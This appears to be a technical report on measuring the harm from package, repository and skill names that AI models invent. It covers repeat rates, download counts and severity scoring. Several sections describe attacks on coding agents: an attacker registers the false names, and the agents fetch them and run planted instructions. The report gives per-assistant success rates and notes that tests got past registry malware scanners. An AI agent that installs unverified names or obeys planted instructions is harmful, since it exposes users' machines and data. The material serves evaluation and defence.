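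There is better evidence that models borrow names from other programming languages. Of the 76,489 distinct false Python names in Spracklen and colleagues' study, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Zheng and colleagues found that 39% of the false crate names that occurred more than ten times, excluding module names, clearly came from another language or platform. Deleted packages explain almost none of the false names. Spracklen and colleagues expected many to be packages deleted since the models were trained, but found only 133.

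### How few names cover most of the errors

Coverage is the share of all false mentions that the *k* most common false names account for. If every name is equally registrable, harmful and likely to be acted on, *L*(*k*) is proportional to the number of false mentions per query times the coverage. An evaluator needs both numbers, because a model that almost never errs can be fairly safe even if a single name accounts for all its false mentions, which is 100% coverage at *k* = 1.

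Coverage can be high for names other than package names, such as the skill names that Yuan and colleagues collected. For repositories, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that the five most common false names covered 24% to 84%, depending on the repository.

For packages, we can work out a minimum from Churilov's study, in which the five models made 6,363 false mentions of 2,282 distinct names.

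| Group of false names | Names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, PyPI | 88 | 2,490 | 28.3 |
| Universal, npm, in a scope that an organisation owns | 4 | 148 | 37.0 |
| Universal, npm, other | 12 | 61 | 5.1 |
| All others | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |
| Total | 2,282 | 6,363 | 2.8 |

The 104 universal names are under 5% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 mentions, about 42% of the total. They may not be the 104 most common names, so coverage at *k* = 104 is at least 42%.

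An attacker could reach less than 42% of the mentions this way, because outsiders can't register the four npm names that are in an owned scope, and PyPI would have refused most of the Python names on Churilov's earlier list. PyPI hasn't said which names it would have refused, so the remaining share is unknown. It would be small if the refused names were the most frequent, as they were on npm.

The 12 remaining npm names also show that a universal name can be rare. A name has to appear at least five times to be universal, once for each model, and these 12 names were mentioned 61 times in total. Eleven of them therefore appeared exactly once in each model's answers to about 20,000 JavaScript questions. An attacker who registered all 12 would have reached less than 1% of the false mentions. An evaluator who reports only the number of universal names would give these the same weight as Python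 names that appear dozens of times.

### What ten runs can show

Ten runs per prompt give only a rough idea of a repeat rate. If a name returns in *x* of *n* runs, the observed rate is *x*/*n*, which we can call *m*. The Wilson interval, which Churilov uses for error rates, is a good choice for small samples. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*m* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

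| Times the name returned in ten runs | 95% interval for the repeat rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% |

So ten runs can distinguish a frequent error from a rare one, but they can't reliably rank two names that reappear five and eight times. With 100 runs, a name that reappears half the time has an interval of 40% to 60%. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so each run should start a new conversation, and the evaluator should check that the service isn't returning a stored answer.

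Averages over many prompts are much more precise. If each of Spracklen and colleagues' 500 prompts contributed one false name, the margin of error on the 43% is about four percentage points. The repeat rate of each name remains uncertain, even for names that never returned. Some of these could have a repeat rate of 20%, which would be valuable to an attacker if many people asked the question.

### Names that a test misses

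When a name doesn't appear in any run, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is *u*, the chance of the name never appearing in *n* runs is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *u* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a name never appears in 300 runs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. The rule is slightly too cautious for small samples; for ten runs it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

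Each model in Churilov's study answered about 40,000 questions. A name that never appeared could still come up in as many as about 1 in 13,000 answers to similar questions. At that rate, it would appear about 75 times in a million such queries.

This limit applies to a name that the evaluator picked in advance. A model can invent a huge number of names, and a test will miss most of the rare ones and overstate the rates of those it finds. For example, a name with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has only a one in three chance of appearing in 40,000 answers. If it does appear, its measured rate will be at least 1 in 40,000, which is 2.5 times its true rate. For the same reason, an evaluator who picks the *k* most frequent names and scores them on the same answers will overstate their coverage. Picking the names from one set of answers and measuring them on another avoids this problem.

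We can estimate how much Churilov's test missed. The 2,178 names that weren't universal had 3,664 mentions. If each had appeared at least twice, they would have had at least 4,356 mentions, so at least 692 of them appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard measure of what a sample missed, is the share of all mentions that belong to names appearing only once. That share is at least 692 out of 6,363, or 11%. If the same models answered a new set of similar questions, roughly 11% or more of their false mentions would be names that didn't appear in the first test.

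Names that the test misses matter more when the attacker has a larger budget. An attacker who can register only ten names will choose common ones, which a large test is likely to find. If the attacker can afford thousands, the missing names could add a good deal to the loss, so the evaluator should say that the score leaves them out.

### The cost of a sweep

A sweep, meaning one pass through a large set of questions, is cheap. Churilov estimates that the 2026 study cost about $1,160 at list prices. That is a little over half a cent per answer on average, though 40,000 answers cost about $11 from DeepSeek V3.2 and about $427 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Uploading a package is free, so an attacker would have to spend roughly as much as the study did to search on the same scale.

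Running every question ten times would cost over $11,000. An evaluator can save most of that by running every question once and repeating only those that produced a false name. In Churilov's study, between 2.2% and 3.4% of each model's answers contained one, or about 5,300 answers in total. Ten more runs of each would add roughly $300. The evaluator can then use the first run to estimate *p*(*e*) and the extra runs to measure the repeat rates. The extra runs shouldn't go into the estimate of *p*(*e*), because they include only questions that had already produced a false name.

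## Finding out whether anyone acts on the error

A registrable name harms nobody until someone acts on it, even if the model produces it in every run. The factor *a*(*e*) in the loss formula accounts for this. An evaluator can measure this factor fairly well for an agent by running the agent and recording what it does. There is much less evidence about people, and most of it comes from download counts, which are a poor guide to the number of victims.

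### From a question to an effect

A false name does harm only if a model gives it in answer to someone's question, a person or agent then fetches the resource by that name, and the resource's content takes effect.

| Link | How to estimate it | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks | Usage logs, or a guess at what users ask | *p*(*e*) |
| The model gives the false name | Repeated runs of each prompt | *p*(*e*) |
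| A person or agent fetches the resource | Agent runs against a private copy of the registry, or a harmless registration | *a*(*e*) |
| The content takes effect | Agent runs on an isolated test machine | *a*(*e*) |

For packages, the last two links are often a single step, because a Python package can run a setup script while it installs. A repository or a skill does nothing until the agent reads its instructions or runs its code. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), a study of skills that make coding agents invent more packages, already measures two of the links separately, recording how often an agent names a false package and how often it issues a command to install one.

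An evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the links to get the probability of the whole chain, but only if each link is measured among the cases that passed the one before. Suppose half of all sessions use an agent that never searches the web and never asks permission. It gives a false name 80% of the time and fetches 90% of the false names it gives. The other half use a more careful agent that gives a false name 5% of the time and fetches 10% of them. Overall, 36% of sessions end in the fetch of a false name. Multiplying the average error rate (42.5%) by the average fetch rate (50%) gives only 21%, because it ignores the fact that the agent that makes more errors is also more likely to fetch them.

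### Repositories and skills, tested end to end

Spira and colleagues made the requests themselves, so they measured every link except the first. They first tested six 2025 models without web search. They gave each model the name of a GitHub repository and asked for the command to copy it, so the model had to supply the owner's account name. Ten of the repositories were trending projects created in 2025, and five were famous ones from 2013 to 2018. Each model answered 100 times per repository.

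The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones, probably because most of the recent projects appeared after the models' training data ended. The 92.4% error rate considerably overstates how often an attacker could exploit the answers, because only 27% of the answers about recent projects named an account that nobody held. Many of the others named an existing account unrelated to the project.

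Average error rates can also mislead, because the models make more errors on recent projects than on old ones. People ask for trending repositories because they are new, so an evaluator who averaged over all of GitHub would underestimate the error rate on those requests.

The researchers also tested 14 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw. They asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install each skill ten times, and 127 of the 140 attempts (91%) led to a name that nobody had registered. Sometimes the assistant dropped a word from the skill's name. Other times the title on the marketplace page differed from the registered name, so even a user who copied the title exactly got the wrong result. But the researchers chose skills whose names were prone to these problems, so the 91% rate doesn't describe a typical skill.

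The end-to-end tests used a sixteenth repository and a single skill, and checked whether an assistant fetched the false version and whether its planted instructions then worked. The attack's overall success rate ranged from 20% to 65% across six coding assistants and from 40% to 100% across three general assistants. The overall rate is the product of the rates for each step, as the result for the coding assistant Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows.

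| Stage | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched the false repository | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Content took effect, once fetched | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Both | 5 of 20 | 25% |

The product is 7/20 × 5/7 = 5/20, or 25%. If an evaluator divided the five successes in the second row by all 20 runs instead of the seven that fetched the repository, multiplying by 35% would give about 9%. That figure is too low because it counts the other 13 runs twice.

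Each coding assistant had only 20 runs per test, so a result of 5 out of 20 has a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 47%. The interval is 8% to 42% for the lowest result and 43% to 82% for the highest, so those two probably differ, but the ranking of the assistants between them is unreliable. The general assistants had only ten runs per test, so even their perfect scores are rough estimates.

The last step, running the hidden code, depended heavily on the model. OpenClaw fetched the false skill in all ten runs with GPT-5.4 Codex and all ten with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The hidden code ran in all ten Sonnet runs but only four of the GPT-5.4 Codex runs, because GPT-5.4 Codex inspected the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them.

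The tests bypassed GitHub's and ClawHub's malware checks. To protect the public, the researchers published only harmless copies and added the planted instructions on their own machine. ClawHub replied that registering a name isn't enough to carry out an attack, because it scans skills and can block downloads. Spira and colleagues point to other work in which simple techniques got past such scanners. A real attacker's success rate would be lower than the published one by an unknown amount.

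### Harmless registrations

To find out whether the public acts on a false package name, a researcher can register it, upload an empty package and count the downloads. Lanyado ran the best-known test in early 2024. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that several models were inventing Python packages, and that one of the names belonged to a real command-line tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the tool's name, and it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

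Lanyado calls these downloads authentic. Lanyado had also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to measure how many downloads came from automated scanners, but the post doesn't give that package's count, so readers can't subtract the scanner downloads themselves. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a summary of the test, puts the figure at more than 15,000 and says it is unclear whether generated code caused the downloads. Some probably had another cause, because Lanyado found the wrong install command in the instructions for a research project at Alibaba, and a person who knew the tool's name could easily have guessed it.

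A case from January 2026 is smaller but has a clearer connection to a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name "react-codeshift", a blend of two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, for the security company Aikido. The name first appeared in October 2025, in a batch of 47 skills that a language model had written. Eriksen registered the name, which is now a safe placeholder. By then, 237 GitHub repositories referred to it, all traceable to that batch and most of them direct copies.

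The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five. Eriksen attributes the 12 to agents following the skill's instructions, since placeholder packages usually get none after the first day. That is a reasonable guess, but a download count doesn't show who or what made the request. Even if Eriksen is right, 237 references produced only two or three downloads a day. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Yam, misreported the references as 237 repositories that had automatically downloaded the package.

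Eriksen reports in *npx Confusion* that Aikido's larger test covered 128 unclaimed npm names and recorded 121,539 downloads between July 2025 and January 2026. The names came from commands in documentation and project files, and there is no evidence that models invented them, so the test measures how people and machines respond to a false name once it is in circulation. Three names, each similar to that of a popular tool, accounted for 79% of the downloads.

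The number of places that mention a name poorly predicted its downloads. One name appeared in 246 npm packages and had 805 downloads, while the most downloaded name appeared in 23 and had 48,356. An evaluator therefore can't estimate *a*(*e*) by searching GitHub for the name.

### Downloads and victims

Many downloads come from machines that never run the package. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that its counts include requests from build servers, mirrors (which keep copies of the registry) and robots that download every package for analysis. Caches lower the count, because reinstalling a package usually uses a saved copy. But build systems that start from a clean machine download the package again each time, so one project can generate hundreds of downloads.

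Automated traffic distorts download counts most for obscure packages. Mirrors copy an empty placeholder just as they copy a popular library, but the placeholder has few real users, so mirrors account for a larger share of its downloads. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors are likely to inflate the counts of less common packages.

Eriksen estimates that each new release on npm gets 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and mirrors. Aikido registered 114 of its 128 names in January 2026, so roughly 7,000 to 11,000 of that month's downloads were probably automated, which casts doubt on part of its total. The busiest day of the test was 16 January, with 4,236 downloads. Much of that may have been scanners inspecting the new packages, though Eriksen presents it as the peak of a growing trend. The main finding stands, because the three leading names got far more downloads than automated traffic could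 plausibly explain.

Evaluators can remove some of the noise. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to count only downloads made with pip, which excludes mirrors that use other software. In its example, pip accounted for 93% of a month's downloads of the testing tool pytest. The filter still counts downloads by build servers and scanners that use pip. A better method is to register several meaningless names on the same day as the false name, give them the same number of releases, and subtract their average download count from the false name's count.

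The remaining count is the number of people and agents who received the name multiplied by the share who acted on it, so it still isn't *a*(*e*). Only the companies that run the assistants could say how many received the name. A registration test can show that a name is dangerous, but it can't distinguish a name that many people see and mostly ignore from one that few people see and nearly all install.

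A count of installations would be more informative. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, cite an earlier experiment by Tschacher that recorded 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks. But counting installations generally requires running code on strangers' computers, which most ethics boards would question. Bagmar and Saraf also mention a natural experiment. Developers who want the Python library scikit-learn often try to install "sklearn", the name they use to import it. The PyPI package with that name is a placeholder with instructions to install scikit-learn instead, and it still had about 1.8 million downloads in a month.

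### When a false belief matters

An agent forms many beliefs before it acts, and most of its mistakes don't affect whether the action is safe. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) propose a test for the ones that do. They studied multimodal agents, which read screenshots and documents as well as text. A claim is "action-critical" if changing it from true to false, or the reverse, would change the correct decision to allow an action, ask the user or block it, while the user's instruction and the tool's rules stay the same.

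Suppose an agent captions a photograph and mentions a dog that isn't there. The caption is wrong, but correcting it wouldn't change what the agent may do. Now suppose a user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the agent misreads the document and believes that someone else's account belongs to the supplier. This belief is action-critical because the system should allow the payment if the belief is true and block it if the belief is false.

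The same mistake can pass or fail the test depending on the action. If the user had asked only for a summary of the invoice, the wrong account would be an ordinary error until someone relied on the summary to pay. The belief that a package name belongs to the library the user needs is critical to an install command. A wrong release date normally isn't critical, but it would be if a rule blocked packages less than a week old. An evaluator can use the test to set *a*(*e*) to zero for errors that couldn't change any decision the product makes. The test works less well for a chatbot whose users act for themselves, because the evaluator doesn't know what they will do with the answer.

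Zhang and colleagues also measured how many unsupported critical claims led to an unsafe action. All 1,103 claims did when nothing checked the agent, 49.6% did when the agent was prompted to be careful, and none did when a separate program required independent evidence for each claim. They replayed recorded plans instead of running live agents. The 100% rate is close to true by definition, since an unchecked agent does whatever it proposes.

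It is less clear that two people would apply the test in the same way. Zhang and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, label 150 claims already labeled action-critical, and it agreed on 95.3% of them. A judge that always answered "critical" would have scored 100%. Because every claim started with the same label, they also couldn't calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

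The judge did worse on the details. Its choice among 11 categories matched the original label for 48% of the claims, and agreement rose to 76.7%, with a kappa of 0.58, when the researchers merged the categories into five. It agreed on whether a claim had trustworthy support in only 33.3% of cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that the judge saw only the text of the claim, while the original labels came from records of where the evidence originated. An evaluator who adopts the test should have at least two people label a mix of critical and harmless errors.

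### Confirmation, search and install checks

Many agents ask the user before they run a command, but this may not make *a*(*e*) small. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence, but Anthropic also had a research vendor show one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

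An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that check the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But a command to install a false package looks much more ordinary than a clearly dangerous command, so people and the automated check would probably both miss more of these installs. According to Eriksen, npm's prompt shows only the package's name and version, not who published it or when.

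Users can also turn confirmation requests off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. If people catch 13.6% of bad commands in the other three quarters, confirmation stops about 10% of bad commands overall. Without better data for a particular product, an evaluator should reduce *a*(*e*) by no more than about 10%.

Searching the web before fetching a repository has a much larger effect. Spira and colleagues analysed 1,381 runs in which the command-line version of Cursor chose a repository to copy. It chose correctly in 93.4% of the runs in which it searched first, and in 0.9% of the others. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs, and the rate varied with the model and how the user worded the request.

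The agent decided when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is too large for the agent's choices to explain much of it. A more serious limitation is that no attacker had registered the false repositories in this test. Once a convincing copy exists, a search may find it. On ClawHub, the real versions of three skills with Chinese documentation didn't appear in the first ten results for an English request, so a false skill described in English would have had little competition.

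Search corrects the name before the agent uses it, so it lowers *p*(*e*) in a score for the whole system. Confirmation and install checks lower the chance of a fetch. An evaluator should count each safeguard at only one link, and shouldn't discount a rate for a safeguard that was already on when the rate was measured.

None of the four coding tools that Bagmar and Saraf tested automatically checked that a package existed or where it came from. They ran the tools with seven models, in nine tool-model combinations, on projects whose setup instructions contained a wrong package name, an untrusted source or a version with known flaws. The agents corrected obvious misspellings almost every time, but some missed plausible alternative spellings, and nearly all accepted untrusted sources.

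The same model could catch an attack in one tool and miss it in another. In one test, changing only the tool cut detection from 10 out of 10 to 9 out of 30. In a similar test with a different kind of untrusted source, the order reversed, and the tool that had done worse caught all ten. An evaluator therefore needs to measure *a*(*e*) for each combination of model and tool. A fixed check of every package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the gap.

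Their scoring method is also worth copying. They checked which packages were on the machine at the end of each run, and counted a warning that came after the installation as a failure. Asking the agent would have given different results, because models that had installed a bad package without comment often recognised the problem when asked about it.

An install check also has to cover every way a package name can reach the installer. *YUL* (2026), which describes a tool that stops agents from adding outdated packages, notes that checks on install commands miss names that an agent writes directly into a project's dependency list. The agent may never run an install command, and the package is fetched later, when a colleague or a build server sets up the project. An evaluator who watches only the agent's commands would record no action for that name, so the test should also inspect the files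 the agent leaves behind.

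## Grading the harm with security severity scores

The remaining factor in the loss formula is *h*(*e*), the harm if someone acts on the false name *e*. Security teams already grade the harm from software flaws, mostly with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. Researchers also use these numbers to weight flaws in AI-written code. The numbers are unsuitable as direct values of *h*(*e*), because CVSS ranks flaws by severity but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. The questions used to set the score are still useful, and some fit a false package name quite well.

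### What CVSS measures

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns CVSS. An analyst scores a flaw by choosing values for a set of metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides these metrics into four groups.

| Group | What it describes | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | How an attacker can exploit the flaw, and the damage if they succeed | Sets the starting score |
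| Threat | Whether attacks or working attack code are known | Can lower the score |
| Environmental | The defences and the importance of the system in one organisation | Adjusts the score |
| Supplemental | Extra context, such as whether an attacker can automate the attack | None |

Five of the base metrics are about exploitability:

- Attack Vector is how close the attacker has to be, from anywhere on the internet to physically touching the machine.
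- Attack Complexity is high if the attacker has to get around a security defence, and low otherwise.
- Attack Requirements records whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, such as the timing of another process.
- Privileges Required is the access the attacker needs beforehand.
- User Interaction is "none" if no one else has to take part, "passive" if ordinary use of the system is enough, and "active" if the victim has to do something specific, such as dismissing a warning.

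FIRST uses "exploitability" to mean how easy a flaw is to attack. This report uses the word more broadly, to include what the attacker gains and others lose.

The other six base metrics rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first on the vulnerable system and then on any other systems the attack reaches.

According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), base scores show only how severe a flaw is, so nobody should judge risk from them alone. They assume a reasonable worst case and an attacker who knows everything about the flaw. FIRST considers a score that includes the threat and environmental metrics much closer to risk, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding them. Even the full score leaves out the number of customers affected and the money lost, which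 FIRST considers outside the scope of CVSS. It also doesn't estimate the probability of attack, which a separate system, EPSS, does.

### Scoring a false package name

Suppose an assistant keeps recommending a package name that anyone can register, and an attacker uploads malicious code under that name. The first difficulty is deciding which system is vulnerable, since the registry and the installer work as designed and the model has only made a factual mistake. The developer's machine is the most sensible choice because the code runs there.

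| Metric | Value | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Fair. The attacker can upload from anywhere, but FIRST rates some attacks that trick a user into opening a file as "local" |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Good, unless the registry or the company scans packages |
| Attack Requirements | None or present | Poor. It depends on how often the model gives the name |
| Privileges Required | None | Good. The attacker needs no access to the developer's machine |
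| User Interaction | None, passive or active | Poor. It depends on who or what installs the package |
| Impact on the machine | High | Good, if the code can run freely |
| Impact on other systems | None to high | Poor. It depends on what the machine can reach |

Attack Requirements has only two values, so it reduces the repeat rate to a yes or no. FIRST defines "none" to mean that the attacker can expect to succeed in all or most instances. A name that reappears in 90% of runs would probably qualify and one that reappears in 5% would not, but names at 60% and 100% would get the same value.

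User Interaction is ambiguous in a different way. A developer who types an install command takes a specific, deliberate step, which suggests "active". If an agent installs the package without asking, "none" seems right, but FIRST's definition also covers processes that a user started, and an agent is arguably one.

Different answers can still lead to nearly the same score. In scoring examples from OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, two combinations fit a malicious package: active user interaction with high impact on every system scores 9.4, and no user interaction with no impact beyond the machine scores 9.3. A name that recurs only occasionally and has to be installed by a person on an isolated machine would still rate as high.

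CVSS is little help in ranking false package names against each other, because the same malicious code does about the same harm on similar machines whichever name delivered it. The names differ mainly in *p*(*e*), *r*(*e*) and *a*(*e*). An evaluator who scores only package names could reasonably give them all the same *h*(*e*) and adjust it only for what the machine can reach.

A severity score could help compare different kinds of errors, but CVSS doesn't cover all of them. Suppose a model invents a login address for a bank, and an attacker registers the domain and collects passwords there. The victim loses money, but the browser and the bank's website both work properly, so there is no vulnerable system to score.

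A CVSS score also doesn't reflect how many people a single registration can reach. The closest metric, Automatable, records whether an attacker can automate the attack across many targets, but it is supplemental and so doesn't affect the score.

An evaluator who uses the whole base score as *h*(*e*) would count some factors twice, because User Interaction overlaps with *a*(*e*) and Attack Requirements overlaps with *p*(*e*). Version 4.0 has no separate impact score, but the evaluator can approximate one by giving the five exploitability metrics the same values for every error and varying only the impact metrics.

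### How FIRST arrived at the numbers

The metrics in version 4.0 allow about 15 million combinations, too many for experts to rank one by one. FIRST sorted them into 270 groups and asked experts to pick the more severe group in each pair they compared. It then used Elo, the method chess organisations use to rate players, to turn those choices into a ranking.

Five members of a committee of more than 30 then marked where in this ranking "low" becomes "medium", "medium" becomes "high" and "high" becomes "critical". FIRST averaged their choices to set the boundaries. Finally, it gave the groups in each band scores from that band's range, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for "critical".

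The experts judged which of two flaws was worse, but not by how much, so a score of 9 doesn't mean three times as much harm as a score of 3. It may mean a thousand times as much, or only twice as much.

### AIVSS and the added risk of agents

AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, builds on CVSS. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. For example, if an attacker can insert commands into a reporting tool's database queries, the damage is limited to the database. An agent with the same flaw might also interpret the stolen data and email it to a competitor.

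AIVSS adds an uplift to the CVSS base score and then scales the total down if defences are in place:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up the scores for ten features of the agent, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The features include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to change its own code. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial defences and 0.67 for strong ones.

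One example is a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 5. A working demonstration exists, and the defences are partial.

1. The gap to the maximum is 10 − 6.0 = 4.0.
2. The uplift is 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94.
3. The total before mitigation is 6.0 + 1.94 = 7.94.
4. The final score is 7.94 × 0.83 = 6.59, which rounds to 6.6.

The agent's features raise the flaw from medium to high, and the partial defences bring it back to medium.

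The uplift can add very little to the score for malicious packages. The closest of OWASP's ten examples is an attacker who plants code in a library that an agent loads when it starts. The example has a CVSS score of 9.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, so the uplift is only 0.44 and the result is 9.7. An agent with none of the ten features would score 9.3, and one with all of them would score 10.0. All these scores are critical, so whether the agent can install packages on its own authority barely affects the result.

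The mitigation factor matters much more. Partial defences would cut the library example from 9.7 to 8.1, which is below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as the floor. A flaw can score at most 8.3 with partial defences and 6.7 with strong ones, so a three-way judgement about defences determines whether it can be critical. OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional and that it will adjust the value as organisations report how well their defences work.

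Without mitigation, the scores cluster near the top of the scale. The CVSS scores in OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are critical. After the uplift, they range from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are critical.

The separate uplift helps a developer choose a remedy. In the example whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant. In such cases, most of the score comes from the agent's features, so OWASP advises restricting what the agent can do. Similarly, a developer may reduce the harm from false package names faster by limiting what newly installed code can access than by retraining the model.

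### Why a benchmark can't average these scores

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank flaws, but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. It tells users not to average the scores and to compare severity bands instead of decimals. A 9.4 and a 9.7 should count as equal because both are critical.

Most benchmarks report an average, but averaging severity scores can rank models in the wrong order even when the scores rank individual errors correctly. Suppose model A makes one error that scores 9.0 and one that scores 3.0, while model B makes two that score 6.5. Model B looks worse because its average is 6.5 and model A's is 6.0. Now suppose that an error costs $500,000 at 9.0, $5,000 at 6.5 and $100 at 3.0. Model A's errors cost $500,100 in total and model B's cost $10,000, so model A does more harm despite its lower average.

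AIVSS subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and adds a share of the difference to the score. This makes sense only if a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which an ordinal scale like CVSS doesn't guarantee. The formula is therefore better understood as a convention for sorting flaws than as a measurement of extra harm.

An evaluator can still count the errors in each severity band, or only the critical ones. These counts depend on the boundaries between bands, which AIVSS takes from CVSS. OWASP treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because the first score is medium and the second is high, although many scores within a band are further apart. An evaluator can check whether a comparison between two models depends on the boundaries by moving them a few tenths and counting again.

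The loss formula multiplies *h*(*e*) by probabilities and adds the results, so harm must be measured on a scale where twice the number means twice the harm. The unit could be money, hours of recovery work, or the number of accounts exposed. If no such estimate is available, the evaluator can assign a weight to each severity band, such as 1 for high and 20 for critical. These weights would be guesses, but the evaluator can publish them so that readers can change them.

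### SSVC replaces the number with a decision

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids the problem by not producing a number. The user answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to an action. For software suppliers, the tree leads to one of four decisions, from deferring the fix to making it immediately.

The version of SSVC in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) has four questions, about whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how useful it is to an attacker, whether it gives partial or total control, and whether it threatens public safety. Usefulness depends partly on whether the attacker can automate the attack, so SSVC partly accounts for reach, which CVSS scores leave out.

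Organisations can build their own decision trees. CERT/CC's *Attack Requirements* provides the CVSS metric of that name as a ready-made question for SSVC, and OWASP is drafting an SSVC approach for agents, to be used alongside AIVSS. The simple tree below, for false package names, is an example made for this reference, not a published standard.

| Can an outsider register the name? | Does it return in at least half of runs? | Could the code reach passwords or company systems? | Decision |
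|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Record it and check again later |
| Yes | No | No | Fix it in the next planned update |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fix it before the next planned update |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fix it before the next planned update |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Block the name immediately |

A developer can use this more easily than a score of 9.3, and anyone who disagrees with a row can change it. The tree is less useful for comparing models. If two models each have one name to block immediately, it gives them the same result even if one model gives the name to a hundred times as many people. SSVC is a good way to decide what to fix first, but a benchmark still needs to estimate the loss.

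### Severity weights on AI-written code

Studies of insecure code have combined severity grades in several ways, and their results show that the choice of method can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the flaws.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven AI tools from around 2024 the same 81 Python tasks and found 995 flaws in the answers. IBM's watsonx had the second-fewest flaws, 120, but about half of them (61) were critical. No other tool had as many critical flaws, and watsonx's made up 18.6% of all those in the study.

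*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses a "normalised security risk score", which is the average severity of the flaws. Each flaw gets 5 points if its severity is high, 3 if it is medium and 1 if it is low. Because the score is an average, it does not measure how many flaws there are. A program with a single high-severity flaw scores 5. Adding four low-severity flaws makes the program worse but improves its score to 1.8.

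Applying the same weights to Morkonda and colleagues' counts shows how misleading this can be. Their study has no low-severity flaws, so the table uses only three weights: 5 points for a critical flaw, 3 for a high-severity one and 1 for a medium-severity one.

| Tool | Flaws | Critical flaws | Total points | Average points per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeWhisperer | 98 | 36 | 364 | 3.71 |
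| watsonx | 120 | 61 | 478 | 3.98 |
| Phind-70B | 148 | 37 | 512 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4o | 150 | 45 | 526 | 3.51 |
| Perplexity | 148 | 51 | 538 | 3.64 |
| Gemini | 158 | 56 | 580 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 | 173 | 42 | 597 | 3.45 |

CodeWhisperer has the fewest flaws and the fewest critical ones, but its average severity is the second worst, while Claude 3 has the most flaws and the best average. Total severity is a more sensible measure because every additional flaw makes it worse, but it depends on the weights. If a critical flaw counts for 5 points, watsonx has the second-best total, but if it counts for more than about 25, watsonx has the worst. Evaluators should publish break-even values like this one so that readers can check whether the weight they would choose is above or below it.

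The counts of critical flaws are uncertain. Morkonda and colleagues graded types of flaws instead of individual flaws, so every case of poorly protected passwords got 9.8 whatever the program did. GPT-4o, one of the tools being compared, also detected 246 of the 328 critical flaws. The paper's text ranks GPT-4o second for critical flaws, but its counts put GPT-4o fourth, behind watsonx, Gemini and Perplexity.

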